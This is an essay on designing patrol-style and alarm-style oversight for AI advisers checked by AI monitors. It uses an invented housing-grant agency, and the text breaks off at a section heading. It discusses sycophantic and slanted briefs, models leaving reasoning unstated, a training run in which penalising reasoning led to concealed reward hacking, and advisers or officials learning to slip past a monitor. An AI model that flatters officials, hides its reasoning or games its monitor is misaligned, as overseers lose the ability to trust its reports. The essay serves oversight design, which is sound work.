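# Police-patrol and fire-alarm oversight of AI advisers that are monitored by AI

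## Two ways of overseeing an adviser

Police-patrol and fire-alarm oversight are two ways for a body that has delegated work to find out whether it is done properly. In police-patrol oversight, the overseer inspects some of the work on its own initiative. In fire-alarm oversight, the overseer first sets up ways for affected or interested parties to complain, then acts when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) introduced the terms in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* to describe how the United States Congress supervises federal agencies. People now face the same choice when they supervise AI systems that write briefs, summaries and recommendations for officials, with other AI systems checking what they write.

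### Why advice is hard to check

An invented agency, with fictitious numbers, shows who the parties are. It awards grants for housing repairs and receives 10,000 applications a year. An AI adviser reads the file for each application and writes a one-page brief that ends in a recommendation. An official reads the brief and decides. The overseer is a legislative committee with a small inspectorate, and it is answerable for the quality of the briefs. The committee can also use an AI monitor, a second system that reads the adviser's work and flags what looks wrong. The affected parties are all those who gain or lose by the official's decision, including applicants, tenants, neighbours and builders.

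The official uses the brief because reading the file takes too long, and for the same reason cannot tell whether the brief is any good. Political scientists treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who is better placed to do it and then cannot watch the agent closely. In *Abdication or Delegation?*, McCubbins names three conditions that together make the principal lose by delegating. The agent can act without prior consent, so the principal can only react. Their interests conflict. And the principal has no effective check on the agent, often because the principal chose the agent for expertise the principal lacks.

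These conditions need some adjustment to fit an AI adviser. The official formally keeps the decision, so the adviser never acts without consent, but in practice the brief determines what the official sees. If it omits a surveyor's letter, the official cannot weigh the letter and has no reason to look for it. A system's advice can also lean one way even if the system has no interests of its own, because its training or the wording of a request can bias it. An official who sees one brief at a time will rarely notice a bias that shows only across hundreds. The lack of a check applies without adjustment, since the official has little to compare the brief with.

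In McCubbins's view, legislators can infer whether an agency serves their purposes without mastering the technical detail of its work, as long as they have enough information from enough sources. Police patrols and fire alarms are two ways of getting that information.

### The argument of 1984

Many scholars of the 1960s and 1970s concluded that Congress barely supervised the agencies. Johnson (2003) reports in *Governing in the Absence of Angels* that the political scientist John Bibby called oversight "the neglected function" in 1968, and that an internal House study concluded in 1974 that Congress was doing very little of it. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that these critics had looked for patrols, found few, and overlooked what Congress was doing instead.

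In police-patrol oversight, on their definition, which Johnson quotes, Congress "examines a sample of executive agency activities" on its own initiative to detect and remedy violations of its goals, and to discourage others by being seen to watch. The tools include reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, sending people into the field and holding hearings, according to Magazinnik's lecture notes in *Introduction to the American Political Process*. Fire-alarm oversight consists of rules, procedures and informal practices that let citizens and organised groups examine agency decisions, accuse an agency of violating Congress's goals, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress.

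The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 is a legal example of such a system. As McCubbins describes it, an agency must give notice before it adopts a new policy, invite comments from everyone interested, deal explicitly with the evidence they present and keep a public record. Each of these duties gives outsiders grounds for complaint and a way to complain. Other statutes give people access to agency documents, or standing to challenge a decision in court.

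Later writers have used the term more loosely. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) describes fire-alarm oversight as what Congress does when something goes really wrong in the executive branch. In the original sense, fire-alarm oversight also requires giving people the means to find out about smaller wrongs, so a committee that only reacts to scandals has not built a fire-alarm system. The difference matters a good deal for AI advice, where scandals may be rare and small wrongs common.

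In Magazinnik's summary, the argument assumes that Congress can use both kinds of oversight, that its members want credit and want to avoid blame because they want re-election, and that agencies act as Congress's agents. McCubbins and Schwartz infer that members will prefer alarms to patrols, and that they will not neglect oversight, since using alarms takes them so little effort. They therefore see the apparent neglect of oversight as a rational preference for alarms.

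They have several reasons for expecting the preference, and figures for the invented agency can illustrate two of them. Suppose that 200 of its 10,000 briefs are bad, and that the inspectors have time to read 500, drawn at random. They can expect about 10 of those to be bad and the other 490 to be sound, so they would spend nearly all their time checking sound briefs, time that a legislator could use for other work.

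The sample also misses most of the bad briefs, leaving about 190 unopened. It can miss a small cluster entirely. If 20 of the bad briefs concern one town, where the adviser misreads an old form of property deed, the chance that a random 5% sample contains none of them is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%, even if the inspectors make no mistakes. For McCubbins and Schwartz, such misses are a political problem because an undetected violation may hurt people whose support a member needs.

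Members of Congress also get more credit for responding to alarms. When a member fixes a problem that someone has complained about, that person will be grateful. A problem found by a patrol may concern no constituent, and McCubbins points out that fixing it then brings no electoral benefit. Fire alarms may cost society as much as patrols, but they cost Congress less, because interest groups and citizens do the watching, and agencies and courts bear part of the cost of sorting out what they report.

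The last reason, which is unrelated to elections, is that legislators often state their goals so vaguely that nobody can say whether an agency has violated them until somebody objects. Suppose the invented agency's statute reserves grants for homes in "serious disrepair", and the adviser's briefs treat a leaking roof as minor. An inspector who reads those briefs has no standard for calling them wrong. When a family with a leaking roof complains, the committee has to decide what it meant by that phrase, so the complaint helps define the rule as well as report a breach of it.

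### What the argument leaves open

These reasons explain why a legislator would choose alarms, but they don't show that alarms find most of the harm. To reach that conclusion, McCubbins and Schwartz assume that people who are harmed will complain. Hall and Miler (2008) emphasize the word "invariably" when they restate this assumption, and observe that scholars know far less about when individual legislators choose to intervene than about the procedures that allow them to. Fire-alarm oversight depends on legislators responding as well as on people complaining.

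McCubbins concedes that members of Congress suffer no political harm when participation in an agency's proceedings is incomplete or even stacked, because diffuse groups that stay silent are unlikely to become an electoral force. This doesn't weaken the account as a theory of what legislators want, but it makes it nearly useless to an overseer who wants to know how many of 200 bad briefs went unnoticed, because that overseer most needs to hear from the people who stay silent.

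The groups that do raise an alarm have a stake in the decision. Bawn, in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, notes that this is true by definition, since fire alarms are groups that the decision affects, and that it makes relying on their reports a problem. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, use a formal model to examine when an overseer can learn from fire alarms.

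Fire-alarm oversight is harder in intelligence work because few outsiders can see anything. For *And Congress Shall Know the Truth*, Grossman and Simon (2008) interviewed former chairs of the two congressional intelligence committees. One of them, Senator Bob Graham, called intelligence "a black box" that lacks the journalists, interest groups and academics who watch the rest of government. He contrasted it with the Walter Reed military hospital, where reporters from *The Washington Post* had exposed what was going wrong. Fire alarms about the intelligence agencies depend on leaks. Congress and the public began to scrutinise the National Security Agency's warrantless monitoring of calls and emails only after *The New York Times* revealed it in 2005. Police patrols did not make up for the lack of outside scrutiny, as Graham recalled that even closed hearings tended to dwell on past problems.

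The intelligence case is extreme, but an advisory brief inside an ordinary agency can also go unread by everyone outside it, even if the brief isn't classified.

### What Congress does, and whether it works

The main empirical challenge to the 1984 argument is that Congress patrols more than the argument implies. In a 1990 study summarised by Johnson, the political scientist Joel Aberbach found that patrolling was more evident than responses to alarms in then-recent Congresses, at least in the domestic policy areas he studied. McCubbins, writing later, still calls fire-alarm oversight the most common type. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) finds that Congress oversees the executive far more often, and in more ways, than earlier scholars had considered.

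Some of this disagreement is about how to measure oversight, which partly determines how much Congress seems to patrol. Researchers have mostly counted the days that committees spend in hearings, a method that treats a day spent on a newspaper's revelations the same as a day of routine inspection. MacDonald (2023) instead used the transcripts of more than 2,700 hearings that the House Energy and Commerce Committee held between 1969 and 2018, and argues that they give a more valid measure of how much oversight the committee conducted.

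Aberbach's explanation is that in the 1970s and 1980s, after Vietnam and Watergate, the public lost faith in government and began to reward legislators more for fixing old programmes than for founding new ones. Members could now claim credit for actively looking for problems. This fits McCubbins and Schwartz's assumption about motives but undercuts their conclusion. The preference for alarms depends on what legislators gain and lose from each kind of oversight, so it can change when those gains and losses change.

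Until recently, almost nobody had measured whether either kind of oversight changes what agencies do. Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, studied this using improper payments, which federal agencies make to the wrong recipient, in the wrong amount or without the required checks. Both political parties want fewer of them. Agencies estimate their rate of improper payments by examining a sample of the previous year's payments, which is itself a kind of patrol. Ban and Hill tested whether an agency's rate fell after Congress called its staff to testify about improper payments, compared with agencies that Congress had not called.

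It did, by about 0.1 percentage points for each year after the hearing, or nearly 0.2 points when Ban and Hill looked at individual programmes. The average rate across programmes rose from 4.0% in 2005 to 5.9% in 2021, after two decades of hearings and five statutes. Even the small effect is uncertain, because the estimates became very imprecise and showed no substantial effect when Ban and Hill switched to a method that avoids comparing newly called agencies with ones Congress had called before.

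Feinstein is more encouraging in *Congress in the Administrative State*, arguing that oversight significantly affects what agencies do even though Congress is poorly designed to provide it. How much oversight achieves may depend on the kind of fault. An agency can stop a specific infraction, whereas an improper payment rate is the sum of thousands of small failures in record-keeping, software and claimants' paperwork. Bad advice from an AI system could take either form. Somebody can correct a single misread property deed, but a slight bias across every brief seems more like the payment problem, which oversight has a poor record of fixing even when everyone agrees on the goal and can measure it.

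Ban and Hill also found that the improper payment rate tended to rise in the year of a hearing. After reading the transcripts, they attributed this to agencies looking harder and so finding more. When someone begins to inspect an AI adviser, recorded errors will probably also rise at first, even if the advice has not got worse.

### Officials already take advice from AI

The best evidence on how officials use these systems comes from AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation based in Germany and Switzerland. Its report *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026) draws on public registers, press reports and answers to freedom of information requests from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one to two hours a day with AI chatbots, entering loose thoughts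 and asking for structure and a few more ideas. When AlgorithmWatch asked for the prompts, his ministry replied that he had used no chatbots as minister. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has said that he tried an AI tool on a pension bill and was astonished at how specific its suggested wording was.

Ordinary civil servants use such tools in larger numbers. Redbox, a British government chatbot for research and summarising documents, had over 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025. By October the government was winding it down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot had become freely available to many departments. The Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT accounts for 2,500 staff. It is harder to establish how much any of this changes decisions. Marsh opens with the suspicion that chatbots supplied the formula behind the American tariffs of April 2025, and calls it unprovable.

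AlgorithmWatch also ran small tests of whether such advice is slanted. In one, a model was prompted to answer two emails, each requesting an evidence-based view on AI regulation. The model replied to the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician, that the evidence better supported strong regulation, and to the office of Merz, on the centre-right, that the evidence better supported caution. It stated medium confidence both times. Each email also set out its sender's worries, and the prompt included an instruction to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. The test therefore cannot separate deference to a politician from deference to a stated opinion, though the distinction hardly matters for the official reading the reply.

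In another test, a model rated the same argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to a university economics institute, and at 0.58 when the prompt attributed it to a foundation known for opposing nuclear power. Many people would instead give extra weight to an argument that had persuaded an opponent. Marsh reports that such reversals were not universal, and presents the tests as illustrations, without estimating how often the reversals happen. Fact-checking would miss this kind of fault, because the statements in the reply could all be true. Marsh found that government guidance tells officials to review AI outputs but does not explain how to detect this kind of bias.

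An AI monitor that reads such advice could weaken part of the 1984 argument against police patrols. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* notes that technology has already made information about government quicker to collect, for the public as well as for Congress. A monitor also does the reading, and could get through all 10,000 of the invented agency's briefs when inspectors could manage only 500. If patrols therefore take much less work, the objections about wasted time and problems missed by sampling lose much of their force, though a monitor is no better able than an inspector to define "serious disrepair". Whether patrols do take less work depends on how much is needed to deal with everything the monitor flags.

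It is just as uncertain whether the people affected can raise an alarm at all. The applicant whose brief omitted the surveyor's letter receives a refusal and may never learn that a brief existed.

Patrols and alarms may also fail on the same cases. Suppose the monitor flags 160 of the agency's 200 bad briefs and misses 40, while complaints expose 50 of the 200. If complaints are as likely to expose the briefs the monitor misses as any others, about 30 bad briefs escape both. If complaints expose every brief the monitor misses, none do. But if the briefs the monitor misses also give applicants nothing to notice, all 40 escape, and nothing in the agency's records shows that they were bad.

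## Setting up an automated patrol

Much of the 1984 case against patrols was about the effort of reading, which an AI monitor greatly reduces. The invented agency can illustrate how much this changes the calculations.

Suppose the agency's repair scheme has gone national and now receives 100,000 applications a year. The AI adviser writes a brief on each, and 1,000 of the briefs are bad. (These figures are also fictitious.) Having a human reviewer check a brief against its file costs $50, and reviewers recognise 80% of the bad ones. Checking every brief would cost $5 million, so the inspectorate checks a random 2% for $100,000. Those 2,000 briefs contain about 20 bad ones, and the reviewers catch 16.

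An AI monitor can read all 100,000 briefs for $5,000. In the agency's tests it flagged 90% of bad briefs and 2% of sound ones, so in a year it should flag 900 bad briefs and 1,980 sound ones. Someone then has to check all 2,880 to find the bad ones. At $50 each, that costs $144,000, nearly 29 times the price of the monitor, so most of the patrol's expense is now follow-up rather than reading.

The automated patrol still costs much less than random sampling for each bad brief confirmed. If reviewers do as well on flagged briefs as on any others, they confirm 720 of the 900 bad briefs, at about $207 each, compared with $6,250 each for the random sample. To find 720 bad briefs by random reading, the reviewers would have to read 90,000 briefs, at a cost of $4.5 million. Even on the old budget of $100,000, the agency could run the monitor, follow up 1,900 of the flags and confirm about 475 bad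 briefs.

### Which of the 1984 reasons survive

Having an AI read the briefs first weakens McCubbins and Schwartz's complaint that patrols waste time. Nearly one in three flagged briefs is bad, compared with one in a hundred in the random sample, so reviewers still spend most of their time on sound work, but no longer almost all of it.

A monitor that reads every brief can still miss errors, though not because of sampling. It will certainly read the 20 briefs in which the adviser misread one town's old property deeds. But if it misreads the deeds in the same way, it will clear all 20 every year. A random sample would at least give a new chance each year of catching the error.

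An automated patrol changes little about who pays. Unlike a fire alarm, it shifts none of the work to interest groups, and the agency's total bill, at $149,000, is 50% higher than it was for the sample. Finding each fault costs far less, but a committee that only wants to minimize spending would still rather wait for complaints.

It is harder to predict whether committee members would gain electoral credit. McCubbins argued that a fault found by a patrol may concern no constituent. But each of the 720 confirmed briefs has an applicant's name on file, and the committee could write to every applicant. People may be less grateful for the repair of a harm they had not noticed, but they would at least know who repaired it.

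That leaves the vagueness of legislators' goals, which faster reading does nothing to cure.

### What the monitor reads

An overseer setting up a patrol first has to decide what to show the monitor. Showing it only the adviser's brief requires the least processing. The monitor can then detect contradictions, loaded wording and confident claims with no stated basis, but it will miss the surveyor's letter that the adviser left out, because nothing in the brief points to it.

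If the monitor also has the source file, it can look for omissions and misstatements in the brief. The file matters because most ways of checking advice need something to compare it with. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reviews methods for detecting sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The most straightforward method compares answers with a dataset of known answers, and another compares them with human judgements about how people ought to behave. An agency has no set of correct answers for its applications, so the file is the closest substitute. The monitor can use it to check whether the brief reports the evidence correctly, but not always whether the recommendation is right.

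Flattery may leave no trace in the brief or the file. Suppose an official types "this one looks like a refusal to me" before asking for a brief, and the adviser argues for refusal to please them. Every sentence in the brief may still match the file, so a monitor needs the conversation to see that the official suggested the answer. *Check My Work?* (2025) tested five models on multiple-choice questions in a simulated classroom and found that they were much less likely to answer correctly when the student had mentioned a wrong answer, mostly because they changed their answer to match the suggestion.

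Even the conversation doesn't show that the official's view changed the recommendation, since the adviser might have recommended refusal anyway. A more direct check is to run the same request again without the official's remark and compare the two briefs. A model's output varies a little between runs, so a single changed recommendation is weak evidence. A pattern of changes towards what officials had said they wanted would be much stronger.

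The monitor should also receive whatever the adviser looked up. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a test in which a model helps someone decide a question such as whether clean-energy tax credits are sound policy. The model learns about the person's politics either from their message or from a tool it has called. In the housing agency, a note on an official's past decisions could influence the adviser in the same way, and a monitor given only the typed messages would miss it.

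The last candidate is the adviser's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, which many models produce before they answer. In that same test, the monitor has to tell from this reasoning alone whether the model shifted its answer towards the person's politics. A companion test adds a sentence to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer. This is a good design for an agency to copy because the experimenters know when they planted an influence and can check whether the answer changed.

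An AI adviser's reasoning can reveal a motive that the finished brief hides. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls visible reasoning a boon for safety researchers. But as the title indicates, a model can leave some of its thinking out. If the reasoning contains "the official seems to want a refusal, so I will leave out the letter", a reviewer has an excellent lead, but innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that the brief is sound.

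The housing agency's patrol therefore seems to need at least the file and the conversation. The adviser's reasoning is also worth having as a source of leads, under conditions that depend on how people use it afterwards.

### What counts as a bad brief

A monitor also needs a standard, and some parts of it are easy to write. A brief should not misstate the file or omit a document that bears on the decision. "Serious disrepair" is harder to write a standard for, because the statute doesn't specify whether a leaking roof qualifies, and any instruction to the monitor will in effect decide whether it does.

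*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) formally divides official actions into those that are clearly permissible, those that are clearly impermissible, and the contested cases in between. A compliance procedure nevertheless has to either pass or flag each action. Where it draws the line is a screening judgement, and a court might draw it elsewhere. In the housing agency, whoever writes the monitor's instructions, quite possibly a contractor, decides a question that the legislature left open, and does so for every leaking roof in the country.

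The overseer can avoid some of this by adding a third result, in which the monitor refers contested cases to the committee as questions about the rule, separately from flags about the quality of a brief. Because the monitor reads every brief, it can report that the adviser treated leaking roofs as minor in 2,000 briefs and as serious in 300, which is inconsistent under any definition. The committee would still have to choose a definition, but it would no longer have to wait for a family to complain to learn that it had a choice to make.

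The agency also needs a standard for flattery. One framework, ELEPHANT, divides it into five behaviours: emotional validation, moral endorsement, indirect language, indirect action and accepting the framing of a question. Most of these suit personal advice better than advice on a grant application, but accepting the framing applies well to both. An official who asks for "the grounds for refusal" has already framed the question, and an adviser who lists only those grounds has followed an instruction and produced a slanted brief. The agency has to decide whether such a brief counts as bad, because if it doesn't, officials can get slanted advice whenever they ask for it.

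Peterson argues that a clear and stable standard lets insiders learn where the line is. To be defensible, a review procedure has to give repeatable judgements and keep records, and both show people what will pass. Peterson models this as political turnover, in which one government builds the procedure and a later one with worse motives inherits it. Once the procedure deters blatant violations, further standardisation can increase the danger, because it mainly helps people who are looking for a lawful-looking way around it.

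The argument is a formal model with no data, and it is mainly concerned with an executive trying to erode democracy. The mechanism also works on a small scale. An official who wants to refuse applicants from one estate could reword the request until the monitor clears the brief. A monitor that sees only the final version would see an ordinary refusal. Keeping every draft and counting the attempts before a brief cleared would expose this probing.

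### Where to set the threshold

Monitors can usually give a score as well as a verdict, and the overseer chooses the threshold score for flagging a brief. A lower threshold flags more bad briefs but also more sound ones. The agency's 90% detection rate and 2% false-positive rate apply to one possible threshold.

If a higher threshold caught 75% of bad briefs and wrongly flagged 0.5% of sound ones, it would produce 1,245 flags. Following them up would cost $62,250 and confirm 600 bad briefs. The agency's actual setting costs $81,750 more and confirms another 120, at about $680 for each additional one. If a lower threshold caught 95% and wrongly flagged 6%, it would produce 6,890 flags. Following them up would cost $200,500 more than at the agency's setting and confirm another 40 bad briefs, at about $5,000 each.

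So the $207 average is a poor guide for setting the threshold. The overseer should compare the cost of confirming one more error with the value of correcting it. Spending $5,000 may be worthwhile if a bad brief typically costs a family an $8,000 repair, but $680 may be too much if most bad briefs contain mistakes that don't change the decision.

The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common bad briefs are. If the adviser improves and writes only 200 bad briefs a year, the same monitor flags 180 of those and 1,996 sound ones. Follow-up still costs $108,800, but only one flag in twelve is right. Reviewers who keep opening sound briefs may start to assume the next one is sound too, which would lower their 80% detection rate.

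This problem can go unnoticed in tests that contain as many bad cases as sound ones, which is a common and convenient design. About 98% of the agency's flags would be right on such a test, compared with 31% in use, where one brief in a hundred is bad. The monitor's detection rate and false-positive rate are the same in both settings. An overseer buying a monitor should therefore ask for the two rates separately, then apply them to the proportion of bad briefs in the agency's own work.

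The threshold affects applicants as well as the budget. If a flag suspends the decision, 1,980 people with sound briefs wait for their grants while someone checks. If flagged decisions go ahead, 900 people receive decisions based on bad briefs, which the reviewers have to reverse later. Holding only the flagged refusals might be a reasonable compromise, since a family wrongly refused may have to live with the leak in the meantime.

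### How accurate monitors have been

The agency's assumed rates are optimistic compared with published measurements. The closest comparison is *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 22 models as monitors on 3,010 samples. Half of the samples contained misbehaviour, and each of those had a harmless counterpart for the same task. One category, with 962 samples, covers sycophancy and bias.

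To build the test set, the researchers took exam-style questions in moral judgement, mathematics and science and added a misleading cue, such as a user's certainty that the answer was D. To rule out ordinary mistakes, they kept a case only if the same model had answered correctly without the cue and switched to the wrong answer with it. The monitor then read the task and the response and judged whether the model had misbehaved. In one version it answered only yes or no, and in another it also quoted evidence. In a follow-up experiment, the monitor first saw a few labelled examples.

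With the bare question, Gemini-2.5-Flash missed 24% of the flattered answers and wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless ones. Asking for quotations cut its misses to 17% but doubled its false positives to 36%. GPT-4o-mini, asked for quotations, missed only 11%, close to the invented monitor's 10%, but flagged 55% of the harmless answers. Yang and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt mostly trades one kind of error for the other. Qwen3-14B, however, made slightly fewer errors of both kinds when asked for quotations, though it still missed 41% of the flattered answers.

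Applying these rates to the invented agency shows what they would cost.

| Monitor and instructions | Bad briefs flagged, of 1,000 | Sound briefs flagged, of 99,000 | Cost of follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented monitor | 900 | 1,980 | $144,000 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, yes or no | 760 | 17,820 | $929,000 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, quoted evidence | 830 | 35,640 | $1,823,500 |
| GPT-4o-mini, quoted evidence | 890 | 54,450 | $2,767,000 |
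| Qwen3-14B, quoted evidence | 590 | 10,890 | $574,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, labelled examples | 500 | 8,910 | $470,500 |

The detection rates differ by less than a factor of two, but the numbers of sound briefs flagged differ by a factor of more than 27. Whether an agency with few bad briefs can afford a patrol therefore depends largely on the false-positive rate. Even a mediocre monitor finds more bad briefs than random reading. If the agency used Gemini-2.5-Flash with the bare question and had only $95,000 for follow-up, its reviewers could check about a tenth of the flags and would confirm around 62 bad briefs, compared with the 16 found in the random sample.

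These rates are a rough guide at best. The models are old by late 2026, and Yang and colleagues mainly chose ones that cost less than $10 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). The best current models would probably do better. But the test may also be easier than an agency's task. Every flattered answer in it is factually wrong, so a monitor that can solve the problem can catch the flattery by checking the answer, whereas a slanted brief on a housing grant may contain no factual error. Measurements of how well monitors catch slanted or unsupported policy advice are hard to find, so an agency would have to make its own.

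If it also trains its own monitor on the bad briefs its reviewers have confirmed, the monitor may become very good at finding those kinds of error but still miss others. Yang and colleagues tried something similar with a small model, Qwen3-4B. Before training, it missed 59% of cases of insecure code. After training on examples of insecure code, it missed none, with 3% false positives, but it missed 86% of cases in which code had been written to game a test. Training it on flattering answers instead led to few misses on almost any kind of misbehaviour, but only because it then flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless work.

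Some studies report agreement between monitors, but agreement does not establish accuracy. *The Silicon Mirror* (2026) tested a method for reducing flattery, with each model judging its own responses. As a check, Gemini also judged Claude's responses, and the two judges agreed on 149 of 150. No human judged them, and the paper acknowledges that a study with human judges would strengthen the result. Two judges can agree because both are right or because both overlook the same thing. If nearly all the responses were harmless, two judges that cleared everything would also agree almost perfectly.

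The same paper describes a kind of flattery that would trouble an agency more than plain agreement. Claude seldom endorsed false claims outright, but it often hedged and praised an idea before correcting it, which could leave a reader thinking the matter was open. In a brief, the sentence "there is some support for refusal, although the surveyor found structural damage" includes the crucial fact but still biases the reader. Whether a monitor flags that sentence depends as much on the standard it applies as on its ability.

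### Who follows up, and with what power

The official who received the brief is the easiest person to ask about a flag, and a monitor could send its warnings directly to that official. But the official may have asked for the brief to be slanted, and may not have time to open the file. The agency's own staff know the rules better, but a confirmed error embarrasses their employer. The committee's inspectors are more independent of the agency but have less capacity. The invented agency might sensibly have its staff check most flags and have inspectors recheck some of those the staff dismissed.

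A reviewer needs the source file, the conversation and the authority to act on the result. They should at least be able to stop a pending decision, have the brief rewritten and reopen a decision already made. If one kind of case keeps going wrong, such as the old property deeds, somebody should also be able to take those cases away from the adviser until its supplier has fixed the fault.

In *Fire At Will*, Alexander and Holloway (2026) model a political administration that can pay to monitor a civil servant, and they treat this monitoring as a police patrol. It may produce hard evidence of shirking, which the administration needs to dismiss the civil servant under just-cause rules. If the administration can dismiss people at will, it judges them by results and never pays to monitor. The parallel with an AI adviser is loose, since software doesn't shirk to save effort, but an agency that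 can cancel its supplier's contract whenever results disappoint similarly has less need of a patrol's evidence than one that must show a breach.

Their model also assumes that evidence of shirking is never false, but an AI monitor's flags are often wrong. In the invented agency, 69% of them fall on sound briefs. A flag should therefore prompt a review, and only a problem that a reviewer confirms should count against an official or a supplier.

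Follow-up can also hide a decline in the adviser. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking. In one of the paper's examples, a system gets 66.7% of its tasks right and a corrector fixes 70% of its errors, so 90% of the finished work is right. Anyone who judges the system by the finished work will overestimate its competence by 35%. Azevedo argues that decisions about how much to trust a system should rest on its record before correction.

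This could easily happen to the housing agency. After reviewers correct 720 bad briefs, 280 remain, and 99.72% of the briefs officials use are sound. Suppose the adviser deteriorates and writes 2,000 bad briefs the next year. The monitor flags 1,800, reviewers correct 1,440, and 99.44% of the finished briefs are sound. That still looks better than the adviser's 99% before correction in the first year, although the adviser's error rate has doubled. The agency should therefore publish the number of bad briefs that reviewers confirmed before correction. A fixed budget for follow-up would obscure even that number, because reviewers would stop when the money ran out.

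Review capacity also limits a patrol. Azevedo derives the share of work that a corrector must check to reach a target accuracy. If a system is right 55% of the time, the target is 80% and the corrector catches 65% of errors, the corrector must check at least 85% of the work. The formula assumes that checking is spread evenly over the work. A monitor that directs reviewers to likely errors can greatly reduce this share, but an agency with a bad adviser may still be unable to afford enough reviewers to make the advice safe to use.

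### Punishing what the patrol reads

An overseer who finds bad briefs will want to penalise them. AI developers often do this through training, in which a system gains rewards for some outputs and loses them for others. An accident at Google shows how this can go wrong.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run that was not part of any production model (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). A penalty for reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task properly, had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

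Anyone judging the run by its reasoning would have reported a great improvement, although the behaviour got worse. If the 26% rise is a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, although the penalty was tested in only one small run.

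Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, offers a general explanation. If training rewards a system for completing a task and penalises it when an imperfect monitor detects a violation, training favours any violation that earns more than the expected penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adviser gains 1 point by leaving out an awkward letter, because officials prefer simple briefs, and loses 5 if the omission is detected. If the monitor catches 90% of clumsy omissions, their average penalty is 4.5 points, so training removes them. If it catches 10% of skilful ones, their average penalty is only 0.5 points, so training keeps them.

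The monitor would then flag fewer briefs as the remaining omissions became harder to see. A 20-point penalty would deter the skilful omissions too, but not those that the monitor catches 1% of the time, and it would heavily penalise every sound brief flagged by mistake. Baum argues that better monitors help but don't remove the underlying incentive, since further training can make a system better at evading them.

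The simplest rule for the housing agency is to use the adviser's reasoning to find bad briefs, and never to reward or punish the adviser for what that reasoning contains. The agency may not control whether this rule is followed. If it sends flagged reasoning to the supplier, and the supplier trains the next version on it, the agency will have repeated Google's accident without training anything itself. The contract should therefore specify what the supplier may do with the flags.

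The finished briefs raise a harder problem, because somebody does have to correct them. Even without training, this can favor briefs that get past the monitor. If staff try 50 versions of the adviser's instructions and keep the one that produces the fewest flags, they may have chosen the version that writes the best briefs or the one whose faults the monitor is most likely to miss. Cutting the supplier's pay for each flag has a similar effect. Penalizing only errors that a reviewer has confirmed against the file is safer, because it rewards accuracy. Some risk remains, because reviewers miss a fifth of the bad briefs they read and never open the ones that the monitor clears.

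The agency also needs a measure that nobody is trying to improve. It could run a second monitor with different instructions and withhold its results from the supplier and the staff who adjust the adviser. If both monitors came to raise fewer flags, the advice would probably have improved. If only the first did, the committee should suspect that the adviser had become better at passing that monitor's checks.

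## Testing whether the monitor and the adviser make the same mistakes

The invented agency measured its monitor's 90% detection rate on briefs that staff had deliberately spoiled, for instance by deleting a surveyor's letter or altering a figure. So the monitor is good at finding the kinds of mistake that staff thought of, but the adviser's own mistakes may be different. Both systems might misread the old property deeds, for example. This would be a correlated failure, in which two systems fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Correlated failure can make a patrol far less effective than it was in tests.

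### What correlation does to a second opinion

Suppose the adviser and the monitor each have to work out from a deed who is responsible for a roof. The adviser gets this wrong with probability *a* and the monitor with probability *m*. If their errors are independent, both are wrong with probability *am*. For example, if each is wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong in 1% of cases, so the monitor is also wrong in a tenth of the cases the adviser gets wrong.

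To allow for correlation, score each system 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. The covariance of the two scores is the probability that both are wrong, minus *am*. The correlation *r* is that covariance divided by the product of the scores' standard deviations, which are √(a(1−a)) and √(m(1−m)). *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) writes out this definition for systems with equal error rates. Rearranging the general version gives

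P(both wrong) = am + r√(a(1−a)m(1−m))

With both error rates at 10%, the square root is 0.09. At r = 0.5, both systems are wrong in 0.01 + 0.045 = 5.5% of cases. The monitor is then wrong in 55% of the cases where the adviser is wrong, even though each system's error rate is still 10%.

The same r can mean different things when the error rates differ. If the adviser is wrong in 1% of cases and the monitor in 10%, r can't exceed about 0.30, even when the monitor shares all of the adviser's errors. If both are wrong in 10% of cases, an r of 0.30 means the monitor shares only 37% of the adviser's errors. An overseer should therefore ask what share of the adviser's errors the monitor also makes, and use r to help calculate it.

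When the adviser and the monitor both get a question wrong, the monitor misses the error only if their wrong answers are compatible. If the adviser wrongly concludes that the landlord must repair the roof, and the monitor wrongly concludes that the council must, the monitor will still flag the brief, though for a bad reason. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the monitor misses every error the two systems share.

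### The agency's 440 missed briefs

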